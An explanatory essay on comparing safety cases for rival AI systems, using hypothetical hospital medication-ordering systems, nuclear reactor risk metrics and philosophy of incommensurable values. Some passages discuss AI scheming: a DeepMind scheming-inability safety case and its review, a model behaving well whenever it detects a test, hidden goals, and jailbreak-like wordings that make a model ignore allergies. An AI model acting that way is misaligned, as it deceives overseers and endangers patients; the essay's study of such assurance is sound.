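# Comparing Safety Assurances Across Rival AI Systems Built on Different Architectures

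## Safety arguments and what makes them hard to compare

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, and researchers and developers began writing them for advanced AI around 2024. Each developer argues from the evidence its system's design allows, which may be test results, inspection of a model's internals, or a mathematical proof that certain outputs cannot occur. Anyone who wants to know which of several rival systems is safest has to compare these different kinds of argument. An assessor is a third party who makes this comparison.

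British nuclear regulators adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). Other industries followed after their own disasters, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Under this kind of regulation, the regulator sets a goal and the developer shows how the design meets it, since the developer knows the technology best and detailed rules would lag behind it. In 2024 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, saw the same advantage for AI and favoured cases "tailored to their specific technical and deployment contexts". This flexibility suits a fast-moving industry, but it also lets developers use different kinds of argument to reach the same goal, which makes their safety cases hard to compare.

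### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and describes the usual division of a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes a fact. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A safety case also includes its context, which is the use and surroundings for which the claim holds.

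A hospital might want software to read doctors' notes and draft medication orders. The developer might claim that the software will seriously harm fewer than one patient per million orders. The evidence might be a trial on past records, and the developer would need an argument for why those records represent next year's patients. The context would include the software version, the wards, and the pharmacist who checks each order before it is sent. Without the pharmacist, the same trial would support a much weaker claim.

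Several parties might want to compare rival safety cases. A regulator may have to decide which of five licensed systems to send its few inspectors to, an insurer has to price the systems, and a government may want to buy one for every hospital in the country. Buyers are perhaps in the weakest position. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) considered whether RobotCorp, an imaginary maker of robots that share a workspace with people, should let a general-purpose AI agent write its product code. They concluded that such customers would benefit from a ready-made safety case for the AI component, which they could build into their own, and that leading developers do not currently supply one. Lee and colleagues propose a registry where oversight bodies could compare systems' verified safety cases, though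 it would first need entries.

### Three kinds of evidence and three invented systems

Behavioural evidence comes from running a system and recording what it does. Interpretability evidence comes from examining a model's weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the numbers it computes for a given input) to learn how it works inside. Formal evidence is a mathematical proof that a system, as described, has a stated property. Three hypothetical systems, all offered to the same hospital for the same job, each illustrate one kind of evidence.

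System A is a language model, a program trained on a lot of text to produce text. Its developer ran it on 10,000 simulated orders, and a panel of doctors judged 4 of them dangerous, including one overdose.

System B is also a language model, and its developer bases the safety argument on studies of its internal activations. Researchers found a pattern of activations that appears when a patient's record includes an allergy. When they erased the pattern, the model began to prescribe the drug the patient was allergic to, so they concluded that the model relies on the allergy record. They also searched for signs that the model was pursuing a goal of its own and found none.

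System C has a different architecture, meaning the design of the whole system, including the type of model and the components around it. A language model drafts the orders, then a small conventional program checks each one and blocks any dose above the limit in the hospital's table. Engineers have proved that no order above the limit can get through.

Real developers mix the three, in very unequal amounts. Lee and colleagues list about forty studies that explicitly use behavioural evidence, about fourteen that use formal methods and six that use evidence about internal mechanisms. How much behavioural evidence can establish is disputed. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) accepts behavioural testing as often adequate for moderate-consequence properties that can be broken into parts, such as demographic bias or a narrow limit on capability.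 It argues that no amount of such testing can rule out hidden objectives, and that interpretability is not yet mature enough to fill the gap on its own. On that view, A's tests are a reasonable way to estimate a rate of overdoses, but they are poorly suited to establishing what B's developer was looking for.

### Claims, units and assumptions

The three developers' results differ in three respects, and an assessor has to deal with each separately.

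| System | What the developer claims | Unit of the result | Assumption that bears most weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dangerous orders are rare | Dangerous orders per 10,000 | Simulated patients resemble real ones, and the model behaves the same outside the test |
| B | The model uses the allergy record and has no goal of its own | No agreed unit | The tools would have found a harmful mechanism if there were one |
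| C | No order above the dose limit gets through | None: the theorem holds or it does not | The dose table is right, and the program runs as the proof describes |

Differences in what is claimed distort comparisons most, because they are easy to miss. C's proof rules out one kind of error completely but does not cover the wrong drug given at a permitted dose. Even a published claim can be too vague to compare with another. Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining it for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised it as unusually explicit but found that Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". They also could not tell whether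 "the AI model" included the tools, memory and guardrails around it, or whether "internal deployment" extended to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers had to set their own threshold for severe harm, which was losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Another team could have chosen a different threshold and might then have ranked Gemini and a rival differently.

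The more visible obstacle is that the evidence comes in different units. There is no way to convert a theorem into a failure rate or add an erased allergy signal to a test score. Shared vocabulary does not help much either, since teams may mean substantially different things by a "robustness claim", as Lee and colleagues point out.

Two safety arguments can make the same claim in the same units and still rest on assumptions of different strength. Suppose the assessor asks A and C only about overdoses per 10,000 orders, and A scores 1 while C scores 0. A's score depends on how lifelike the simulated patients were, and C's depends on the accuracy of a table that somebody typed in. If one decimal point in that table is misplaced, C will pass a tenfold overdose every time a doctor's note leads the model to draft one.

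One real example is the Google DeepMind case's assumption that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a top human expert to do severe harm. The stated reason is that people under ordinary company oversight cannot do such harm. The reviewers traced the support for this premise to a short paragraph of analogy and offered counterexamples that required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012 an erroneous code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of runaway orders. The case's careful capability tests therefore depend on a premise with far weaker support than the tests themselves, and a reader who compared only test results across developers would miss this.

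### Commensurable and comparable

It is tempting to conclude that A, B and C cannot be compared because they share no unit. That does not follow. Two things are commensurable when they can be measured on one common scale, so that an assessor can say how much safer one is than the other. They are comparable when an assessor can order them as better, worse or equal, with or without such a scale. (Usage varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reserves "incommensurable" for pairs of which neither is better and which are not equally good, and some philosophers treat the two words as synonyms.)

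The philosopher Ruth Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* separates the two ideas with the example of justice and mercy. No unit measures both, Chang observes, yet a state policy of proportionate punishment plainly does more for a government's legitimacy than one traffic warden's decision to let a driver off. The hospital can likewise compare A and C without converting the theorem into a rate. Suppose the language model inside C is the same one sold as A, so that C is A with a gate added. As long as the gate never blocks a dose that a patient needs, C is at least as safe as A, and it is safer if the model ever drafts an overdose.

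Chang adds that every comparison holds with respect to something, which she calls the covering consideration. For example, chalk can be worse than cheese as food, but not simply worse. If the consideration does not apply to one of the items, they are noncomparable, as the number four and beauty are with respect to tastiness. C's theorem and A's tests are likewise noncomparable with respect to pass rate, because a theorem has no pass rate. Assessors can instead compare the systems on something both have, such as harm to patients in this hospital. An outcome measure, a quantity defined by harm in the world, is meant to supply such a consideration.

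### Neither better, worse nor equal

A harder problem is that two options may remain incomparable even after the assessor has fixed the question. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that some options are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. His example is a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be.

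This is the small-improvement argument. Raz popularised it in 1986, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces versions about preferences back to the 1950s. Applied to the hospital, with A+ as a version of A that produces 3 dangerous orders in 10,000 where A produced 4, it runs as follows:

1. A is neither safer nor less safe than B.
2. A+ is safer than A.
3. A+ is not safer than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally safe.

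The last step holds because, if A and B are equal, anything better than A is also better than B. So if A+ > A, then A+ > B, which contradicts the third line. The third line looks plausible because an assessor who could not choose between A's test record and B's inspection report would be unlikely to be swayed by one failure fewer.

The obvious objection is that one system is safer, or the two are equally safe, and the assessor just doesn't know which. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, answers with cases where ignorance is hard to believe. In one, somebody tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, finds neither better, and finds that a slightly more fragrant tea is still not better than the coffee. Ignorance is hard to believe here because that person is the authority on how the drinks taste to them.

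An assessor of AI systems has no such authority, and here the objection seems stronger than it is for careers. If "safer" means fewer expected deaths in a stated use, then each system has an expected number of deaths, and A must be safer than B, less safe, or equally safe. The second and third lines then give no reason to deny that A and B are ordered, only that the assessor hasn't found out how. Raz's possibility returns when safety covers several harms. Suppose A causes more overdoses and B leaks more patient records. Counting patients doesn't settle how many leaks are as bad as one overdose, and if A caused one fewer overdose, the assessor may well still be unable to rank the two systems.

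Another reply attributes the difficulty to vagueness. John Broome argues that in such cases it is neither true nor false that one option is better, much as it is neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. His central principle has drawn many counterexamples, but his account fits some of what the reviewers found in the Google DeepMind case. When nobody has defined "severe harm", two systems are hard to compare partly because the term is vague, and defining it removes that part of the difficulty.

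### Chang's fourth relation

Chang argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par". In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and they are not equally creative. She imagines a line of sculptors running down from Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect, to a hopeless one she names Talentlessi. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi because he is far better. A small change in one respect surely cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart is also comparable with each sculptor up the line, including Michelangelo.

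The same chain argument applies to the hospital. If we add dangerous orders to A's record a few at a time, we eventually reach a version that endangers one patient in ten. That version is clearly worse than B, on any reading of B's evidence that makes B a serious candidate. If Chang is right, removing those orders a few at a time never makes the two incomparable, so A itself is comparable with B. If A is neither safer than B, less safe, nor equally safe, the two are on a par.

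Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the steps exploit the vagueness of "comparable with", in the way that a heap of sand seems to survive the loss of any single grain. Chang had anticipated this objection and suggested that comparability is all or nothing, though she conceded that this may not be decisive. She also limits the argument to cases where an assessor can trade one respect off against another. An assessor might instead follow a strict rule under which one system beats another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If A scores (10, 9) and B scores (9, 10), this rule leaves them unordered. If B's first score rises by one point, giving it (10, 10), B wins. A small change has then made an incomparable pair comparable, which the argument assumes cannot happen. So whether A and B are on a par or incomparable can depend on the assessor's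 method as well as on the systems.

### What follows for a full ranking

A full ranking places every pair as better, worse or tied. If Raz is right about A and B, no such ranking is correct. Calling them tied does not help, because if A equals B and A+ is better than A, then A+ must also be better than B, which the assessor denied. Parity also rules out a full ranking, since A and A+ can both be on a par with B while A+ is better than A. The assessor can honestly publish only a partial order, with A+ above A and B unranked against both. Chang complains that partial orders describe too little, and the complaint is fair for a reader of safety ratings. A blank between A and B could mean that they are on a par, that they are incomparable, or that nobody has enough data, and more testing would fill the blank only in the last case.

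The hospital still has to buy a system. Amartya Sen distinguishes choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one that no other option beats. By the second standard, the hospital may choose either A or B, and may let price decide. Chang is stricter. She thinks a choice between options on a par can be justified, but not one between truly incomparable options.

The permissive standard can allow a series of switches that leaves the hospital with a worse system. Suppose the hospital replaces A with a slightly worse version of B, which it cannot rank against A. A year later it switches to a slightly worse version of A, which it cannot rank against that version of B. Each switch was defensible, but the hospital now has a system plainly worse than the one it started with. Broome discusses this puzzle in terms of careers, and answers that someone who gives up music for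 law has also turned down every lesser career in music. For a hospital, or a regulator that approves one update after another, this would mean checking each new system against all the systems it has replaced, not just the latest.

### Proposals for clearer cases, and their critics

These puzzles become serious only when two developers have made definite claims about the same use, and most published work does not yet make such claims. Lee and colleagues found that authors often claim a system is "no worse than" some baseline without saying how safe the baseline is or what margin they allow. Many also omit how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence is, and at most a tenth of the studies tie claims to monitoring after release. Lee and colleagues propose templates that would require developers to state any comparator or threshold they use, the standards their evidence meets, and the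 events that would require a new assessment.

Comparing each system with a baseline would help with vague claims, but less with ranking. If the developers of A and B each show that their system is no less safe than last year's version, that doesn't establish whether A or B is safer. Even using the same baseline for both would show only that each is at least as safe as that baseline.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), specialists in conventional safety engineering, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. In their view, too many AI safety cases amount to a developer testing a finished model and reporting no problems. Aircraft engineers test too, but they can call an engine safe because of decisions they made and recorded throughout its development. Feakins and colleagues would start by identifying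 hazards, the potential sources of harm in a given use, then estimate the risk of each and keep the case up to date until the system is retired. They also oppose turning safety arguments into fixed standards, so they would probably not welcome templates that did so for the sake of comparison.

Two things weaken their position somewhat. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what a large model can do after training it, so they cannot trace every hazard to a design decision as an engine maker can. The older tradition's record is also weaker than its reputation suggests. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that some critics find little robust evidence that safety cases work as a method of regulation, and they cite the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft as a warning that a safety case can become mere paperwork.

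The list of hazards is still the most useful thing for an assessor comparing rival systems to borrow, because hazards depend on how a system is used, not on its architecture. The hospital could list overdose, wrong drug, missed allergy and omitted dose before seeing any product. C's proof would then apply to overdose and B's allergy finding to missed allergy, while A's 10,000 simulated orders would apply to all four hazards, but with only 4 failures in total.

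## Choosing one claim and one outcome measure for every design

Even with a shared list of hazards, the developers of A, B and C could make different claims about those hazards. So the assessor's first job is to write one claim, before looking at anyone's evidence, and ask all three developers to support it.

### Writing the claim

For the hospital, the claim might be: "During its first twelve months on the general wards, where doctors and nurses use the system to draft medication orders and a pharmacist checks each order before sending it, the system will seriously harm fewer than one in 100,000 patients through an overdose, a wrong drug, a missed allergy or an omitted dose." The threshold is invented, and a real hospital would set its own with its clinicians, but the rest of the wording matters more for comparison.

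Different permissions would distort the comparison. If A could send orders straight to a dispensing machine while C could only draft them, A would look more dangerous largely because of its permissions, which the hospital could change in the settings. The users also need to be comparable, since a test with senior pharmacists writing tidy notes is easier than one with junior doctors at four in the morning. The period has to cover updates, because a developer who replaces the model every month is making a claim about twelve models, most of which don't exist yet. The assessor also has to define in advance where serious harm begins, which Google DeepMind did not do in its scheming case.

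The choice of denominator is easy to overlook. Suppose A drafts one order for a week of antibiotics and B drafts a separate order for each of the 21 doses. If each system harms one patient in every 10,000 courses of treatment, A harms one patient per 10,000 orders and B one per 210,000. B looks 21 times safer only because its developer split the same work into more orders. Counting harm per patient treated removes the difference.

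### A claim that fits only one design

A claim can sound neutral and still assume a particular design. "The system refuses harmful requests" is a natural claim to make about a language model, and it would suit A if A had been trained to decline dangerous orders. Suppose the assessor gives A and C the same 1,000 notes, each containing a mistaken request for a dangerous dose. A declines 950 and drafts orders for the other 50. C's model never declines anything, so it drafts 1,000 dangerous orders. The gate blocks 995 of them and misses five because somebody typed the wrong limit into the dose table. The pharmacist therefore receives far fewer dangerous orders from C than from A, even though C's refusal rate is zero and A's is 95 percent.

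C's developer could ask the assessor to count a blocked order as a refusal. That seems fair, but the claim would then be about whether dangerous orders reach the pharmacist, and it would be clearer to say so. Some designs have no refusals to count under either definition, such as an ordering form with a fixed menu of safe doses, where nobody can request a dangerous one.

The refusal claim also leaves out harm that starts from a harmless request. If a doctor writes a correct note and the model misreads milligrams as grams, there was no harmful request to refuse. Refusals can hurt patients too. Some cancer patients need unusually high doses of morphine, and a test that treats every high dose as harmful would credit A for declining to draft one. The patient would go without pain relief, and the hospital lists omitted doses as a hazard.

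The other two developers could just as easily choose a claim that favours their own system. "No order exceeds the dose limit" suits C, and "the model has no goal of its own" suits B, whose developer is the only one to have searched for such a goal. A claim about harm to patients favours none of the systems in advance, though all three developers will find it harder to support.

### Why core damage frequency stopped working

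American nuclear regulators relied for decades on a measure tied to one kind of reactor. The measure caused little trouble until developers proposed other kinds.

*Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) traces the measure to 1986, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a set of safety goals, two of them numerical. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes. These goals concerned harm and in principle applied to any reactor, but they were very hard to use because nobody can directly measure so small an addition to the death rate.

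NRC staff therefore derived substitutes that engineers could calculate more easily. The best known is core damage frequency, the expected number of times a year that an accident will severely damage a reactor's fuel and release radioactive products from the fuel. The staff's target was less than one such accident per 10,000 years of operation. A second target, for accidents that also release a large amount of radioactive material into the environment, was one per million years. Core damage happens after the first fault but before any harm to the public, so an analyst can estimate its frequency without working out where the wind would carry a release or who would breathe it in.

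The substitute depends on the link between core damage and deaths, which staff worked out for a large water-cooled reactor. White notes that they assumed a plant producing 2,441 megawatts of heat, with a failure that let radioactive material bypass the containment building. A microreactor might produce 5 megawatts, about 1/490 as much, and hold far less radioactive material. If both reactors had the same core damage frequency, a regulator who ranked them on that measure would rate them equal, even though people living near the microreactor would face much less risk.

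Molten salt reactors pose a more basic difficulty because many designs dissolve the fuel in hot liquid salt, leaving no solid fuel rods to melt. In its replies to public comments on a new licensing rule, the NRC (2026) acknowledged that there may be no meaningful way to define core damage for such reactors. In *Modernization of Technical Requirements for Licensing of Advanced Non-Light Water Reactors*, a report for Idaho National Laboratory, Moe (2020) adds that even where engineers can define core damage for a new design, it may mean something fundamentally different than in a water-cooled reactor.

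Engineers can always invent a substitute measure for each design. Moe's examples include the frequency of sodium boiling in a reactor cooled by liquid metal, and the frequency of a particular loss of cooling in a gas-cooled one. Such figures help the people designing each reactor, but no one can use them to rank the two reactors. A refusal rate has the same limitation because it measures an intermediate event, and how much harm follows depends on the rest of the system.

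### Plotting frequency against dose

To compare different reactors, regulators chose to measure radiation exposure at the edge of the site, because any reactor can expose a neighbour to radiation, whatever its fuel or coolant. The NRC's *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive, Risk-Informed, and Performance-Based Methodology* (Regulatory Guide 1.233, 2020) endorses a method of this kind for reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant. The method was written by the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association.

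Designers first list event sequences. A sequence starts with a fault or an outside hazard such as an earthquake, continues through the plant's response, including any safety equipment that fails, and ends in a final state that may include a release. Designers group similar sequences into families. For each family, they estimate how often it will occur per plant-year and what radiation dose a person at the site boundary would receive in the following 30 days. They plot each family as a point on a chart of frequency against dose.

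The guide sorts events into three categories, from most to least frequent: anticipated operational occurrences, design-basis events and beyond-design-basis events. The designer assigns each family of event sequences to a category by its mean estimated frequency, but has to evaluate it in both categories if its uncertainty band, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, crosses a boundary. Suppose the boundary between the two rarer categories is one event per 10,000 years, and a family has a mean frequency of 0.8 per 10,000 years, with a band from 0.2 to 3. The designer has to evaluate that family as both a design-basis event and a beyond-design-basis event. Without this rule, a designer could avoid the more demanding analysis by slightly lowering one uncertain estimate.

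An assessor of AI systems could apply the same rule to both severity and frequency. If doctors cannot agree whether a given overdose would cause serious or temporary harm, the developer could assess it as both.

For each design-basis event, the designer also analyses a harsher version in which only the equipment classed as safety-related is available to respond. The hospital could similarly request a second estimate that assumes no pharmacist checks the orders. Two systems that look equally safe with a pharmacist might differ a good deal without one, and the hospital would want to know that before a staff shortage.

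### Why the target is not a limit

The chart includes a target curve, which allows larger doses for rarer events. NRC staff warn that the curve is neither a set of acceptance criteria nor a regulatory limit, although it looks like a line between acceptable and unacceptable plants.

One reason is that the curve's fixed points differ in unit, timescale and distance from the figures in NRC regulations, which had to be converted to a common form to fit on one chart. For example, one fixed point lies at 750 rem over 30 days, with a frequency of 5×10⁻⁷ per plant-year, or once in two million years. The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and an average person near the site boundary receives about 0.025 rem from natural sources in 30 days. The NRC's safety goals also deal with very rare and severe accidents, but they limit a person's chance of dying, and the staff say that this point on the curve does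 not directly represent that limit.

The curve also applies to one family of events at a time, and a plant has many. Imagine a plant with ten kinds of severe accident, each expected at a rate of 4×10⁻⁷ per year and each giving a dose of 700 rem at the boundary. All ten fall just inside the target. If each accident gave the average person living within a mile a one-in-five chance of dying soon afterwards, the combined risk would be

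10 × (4×10⁻⁷) × 0.2 = 8×10⁻⁷ per year,

which is above the 5×10⁻⁷ that the method allows for the whole plant. A designer could also make a bad sequence look better by splitting it into several rarer ones. Grouping similar sequences into families makes this harder, and adding up the risk from every family catches what the grouping misses.

The method therefore includes three limits on the whole plant:

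| What the designer adds up | Limit per plant-year | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of any event giving more than 100 millirem (0.1 rem) at the site boundary | 1 | Annual exposure limit for the public |
| Average person's risk of early death, within 1 mile of the boundary | 5×10⁻⁷ | 1986 safety goal for prompt deaths |
| Average person's risk of fatal cancer, within 10 miles of the boundary | 2×10⁻⁶ | 1986 safety goal for cancer |

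Under the 0.1 percent rule, the last two limits imply that a person's ordinary risk is about 5 in 10,000 a year for accidental death and 2 in 1,000 a year for fatal cancer. The plant may add up to a thousandth of each.

It might seem simpler to combine everything into one number. Moe gives the usual formula, in which the analyst multiplies the frequency f of each event by its consequence c and adds up the results:

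R = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + fₙcₙ

Suppose plant P's only possible accident gives a dose of 0.2 rem once in 100 years, and plant Q's gives 200 rem once in 100,000 years. The expected dose, R, is 0.002 rem per year for both. But Q's accident is well above 100 rem, the threshold for early death cited by one commenter on the NRC's new rule, while P's is far below it. Someone who cares only about expected dose should be indifferent between the plants, but many people living nearby would not be. Separate limits for small doses, early deaths and cancers show some of this difference, but they don't settle how to rank a plant that does better on one and worse on another.

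The plant-year is one of two smaller features of the method that would carry over to AI. Some new plants will have several small reactors side by side, and Moe recommends calculating risk for the plant as a whole, including accidents that involve more than one reactor. Analysts who looked at each reactor separately would miss those accidents. Similarly, an AI developer sells the same model to many hospitals, and one faulty update could harm patients in all of them at once.

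The other is the difference between relative and absolute risk. Engineers often rank a plant's components by their share of that plant's total risk. As Moe points out, the total for a new design may be tiny, so a component with a large share may still matter little. The method therefore also measures components against a fixed level of acceptable risk. AI developers who report that a new safeguard cut dangerous outputs by 90 percent are giving a relative figure. If the old rate was 100 per million orders, the new rate is 10, and a rival with a rate of 5 without the safeguard is still safer.

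### When each developer chooses the measure

Regulatory Guide 1.233 offers one acceptable method, but applicants can use others. When the NRC began writing a full set of rules for new types of reactor, its staff produced drafts, from 2020 onwards, that would have required every applicant to meet the 1986 health goals. White reports that all four commissioners rejected this requirement in their votes, and that in March 2024 the Commission told the staff to require instead a "comprehensive" measure approximating the plant's total risk, and to let each applicant propose that measure.

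White objected that the staff's version would have forced nearly every applicant to produce a detailed probabilistic risk assessment, a full calculation of accident sequences, their frequencies and their consequences. That is a heavy burden for the developer of a very small reactor, who may be able to show more simply that even the worst accident would do little harm.

The final rule, known as Part 53, followed in March 2026. The NRC (2026) announced it as a licensing route for any type of reactor, without requirements written for water-cooled designs. *A Perspective on Systematic Risk Evaluations* (Reckley, 2026) describes the central test, which is that the applicant's risk metrics must meet objectives that are acceptable to the NRC and "provide an appropriate level of safety". Applicants may use the 1986 health goals or develop their own measures, and they may use other systematic methods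 instead of a probabilistic risk assessment or alongside one.

Reckley, the technical lead for Regulatory Guide 1.233, describes an alternative that NRC staff considered in an earlier draft of the rule. A developer would identify a single event at least as bad as any that could plausibly happen and show that it would expose people off the site to no more than 2.5 rem in the first year. The developer could then focus less on how often accidents happen. The staff dropped this option, but it shows how far two acceptable safety arguments could differ.

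Suppose one applicant reports a cancer risk of 1×10⁻⁷ per year, and another reports that its worst plausible accident would give a neighbour a dose of 1 rem. Both plants may well be safe enough to license, but nobody can rank them from these figures, because the first combines likelihood with harm and the second leaves likelihood out. To rank them, someone would have to ask the second developer for the analysis that the rule allowed it to skip.

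Several people raised versions of this problem when the NRC asked for comments. Romney Duffey wrote that the proposed rule did not discuss the "key question" of whether one reactor is safer than another. Another commenter warned that the NRC would hold similar applicants to different standards. The NRC told Duffey that it does not intend to establish a reactor's safety by comparison, and it pointed to the rule's other requirements as a source of consistency.

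Developers also objected to the proposed rule. The Breakthrough Institute's *Making Part 53 Work for Advanced Reactors* argued that the NRC had not defined "an appropriate level of safety" and that a newly invented metric would lack the decades of precedent behind core damage frequency. An applicant might spend years on a measure that the NRC would then reject. In August 2026 the NRC published a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, describing approaches that its staff would accept. The guide should make licensing more predictable, but it will make reactors easier to compare only if most applicants choose the same approach.

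Part 53 is defensible as a licensing rule because the NRC has to decide about each plant separately and can ask for more evidence whenever it is unsure. But it would be a poor model for an assessor comparing AI systems. If the developers of A, B and C each picked their own measure, all three might satisfy a regulator, but the hospital still couldn't compare them.

An assessor could still allow some flexibility by letting a developer submit an upper limit on harm instead of a full estimate, as long as both use the same unit. If the ordering form with the fixed menu could harm at most 2 patients in 100,000, and A's lowest credible estimate is 5, the form is safer and its developer needs no elaborate model. If A's estimate ranged from 1 to 5, the limit would not be enough to rank the two systems, and the assessor would have to ask for more evidence.

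*Risk Metrics for Advanced Reactors* (Thornbury, 2025) outlines a compromise from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body. Every design would report a common public-safety metric based on radioactive release or dose, along with a preventive metric suited to its own technology, such as core damage frequency or something similar. The common metric would be used to compare designs, and the preventive metric would let engineers notice trouble before it reached the public.

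### A draft measure for the hospital

The three AI systems could follow the same division. The common measure would be the expected number of patients harmed per 100,000 treated during the first year. The assessor would report it separately for temporary harm, serious harm and death, each with a 5th-to-95th percentile range. The assessor would also list separately any single fault that harms ten or more patients, because an average over all patients would hide it. Each developer could also track its own preventive measure, such as dangerous drafts for A, errors in reading the allergy record for B and blocked orders for C, but the assessor would not compare these measures with one another.

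For an overdose, a wrong drug or a missed allergy, the calculation follows an order from the doctor's note to the patient:

expected harm = n × d × g × m × s

Here n is the number of chances for that error per 100,000 patients, and d is the probability that the system drafts a dangerous order at each chance. The probability that the order passes any automatic check is g, which equals 1 for A and B because they have no gate. The probability that the pharmacist misses the error is m, and the probability that the patient then suffers harm of the given severity is s. Omitted doses need a separate calculation because C's gate can cause the harm by blocking a dose the patient needs.

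In the formula, A's tests and B's allergy study bear on d, although B's study does not yet supply a number. C's proof bears on g. No developer has offered evidence about m, even though the pharmacist may prevent more harm than any feature of the software.

The hospital can estimate some of these quantities. Its records should give a fair estimate of n, and clinical studies of medication errors can help with s. To measure m, the hospital could put deliberate mistakes in the pharmacist's queue, with a second person ready to stop any the pharmacist misses. It would have to repeat the test for each system and again after several months. A pharmacist who has seen a thousand correct orders from A may check the next one less carefully, and a fluent explanation could make a wrong dose harder to spot.

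Rare and deliberate failures are harder to estimate. The term d should include the chance that a model is covertly pursuing an aim of its own and drafts a harmful order on purpose. Ordinary tests cannot reliably estimate this chance, because such a model could behave well whenever it detected a test. B's inspection does not provide a reliable estimate either, because nobody knows how often that kind of search would miss a real case. The success rate of attacks is also hard to estimate, because attackers adapt. If someone discovers a wording that makes A ignore allergies, the rate could rise from nearly zero to nearly one within a day, and last year's rate would no longer be a useful estimate.

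Nuclear analysts face a milder version of the problem. Duffey objected to the NRC's accident categories partly because no one can verify such low frequencies from experience. But analysts can estimate the frequency of a rare accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, many of which engineers have seen fail. C's gate, a small conventional program, may allow a similar estimate. A large language model has no equivalent set of parts with known failure rates, so an estimate for a rare failure of A or B is based on much less evidence.

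The assessor should mark such entries "not estimated" and leave them out of any total. Entering zero would favor the developer who had investigated least. If B's developer estimated the harm from attacks at 3 patients in 100,000 and A's developer offered no figure, treating the missing figure as zero would make A look safer by 3 patients in 100,000. The assessor can compare A and B on the hazards that both developers have estimated, and list the others beside the result.

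## Testing rival systems on equal terms

The hospital's calculation needs a value of d, the chance of a dangerous draft, for each of A, B and C. Each developer could supply one from its own tests, but separate developers' results are seldom comparable, even when their tests share a name. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay whose author also wrote OpenAI's critique of the coding test SWE-bench Verified, describes how companies' methods differed on that test. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of its 500 tasks, while OpenAI used 477 from its o3-mini model onwards. Google averaged Gemini 3's score over 10 trials, while Anthropic averaged over 5 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 25 for Opus 4.6, yet readers still compared the scores. An assessor can avoid these differences by running all the tests itself, under conditions fixed in advance.

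### What the assessor has to hold equal

Access covers each system's version, settings and safeguards. If the assessor tests A with its developer's content filter on and B with no filter, the result may reflect the filter more than either model. The assessor should test the complete system, because that is what the hospital would buy. Testing should preferably be done through an ordinary customer account, so that no developer can supply a version made more careful for the test.

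A model's tools can affect its safety test results as much as the model itself does. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, review 40 safety tests for agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a web browser. They cite an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which removing one tool cut the rate of scheming from 59 percent to 3 percent. Testing every model with the same scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, also favours models whose developers trained them on something similar. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests testing each model twice, with a standard set-up and with its developer's own, and reporting both results.

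Testers also have to give every system the same cases. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected ratings of 13 language models from more than 700 clinicians. Raters failed GPT-4o on accuracy 35 percent of the time and never failed Llama 3.3 on it. But GPT-4o's cases included images of heart traces, on which it failed 53 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3 had no image cases. Elhassan and colleagues warn readers not to treat the figures as a ranking.

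Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's abilities, matters most when a developer claims that its system can't do something harmful. If testers spend an afternoon on one system and two weeks on another, the first may look safer only because they had less time to find a method that works. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies put too little effort into elicitation, and that outsiders can't tell how much the companies underestimate their models as a result. The assessor should give attackers the same time and budget for each system and let them look for its own weak points, which for C might be the dose table. If attackers instead spend a month learning to fool A and then replay the same prompts on B, B has an unfair advantage.

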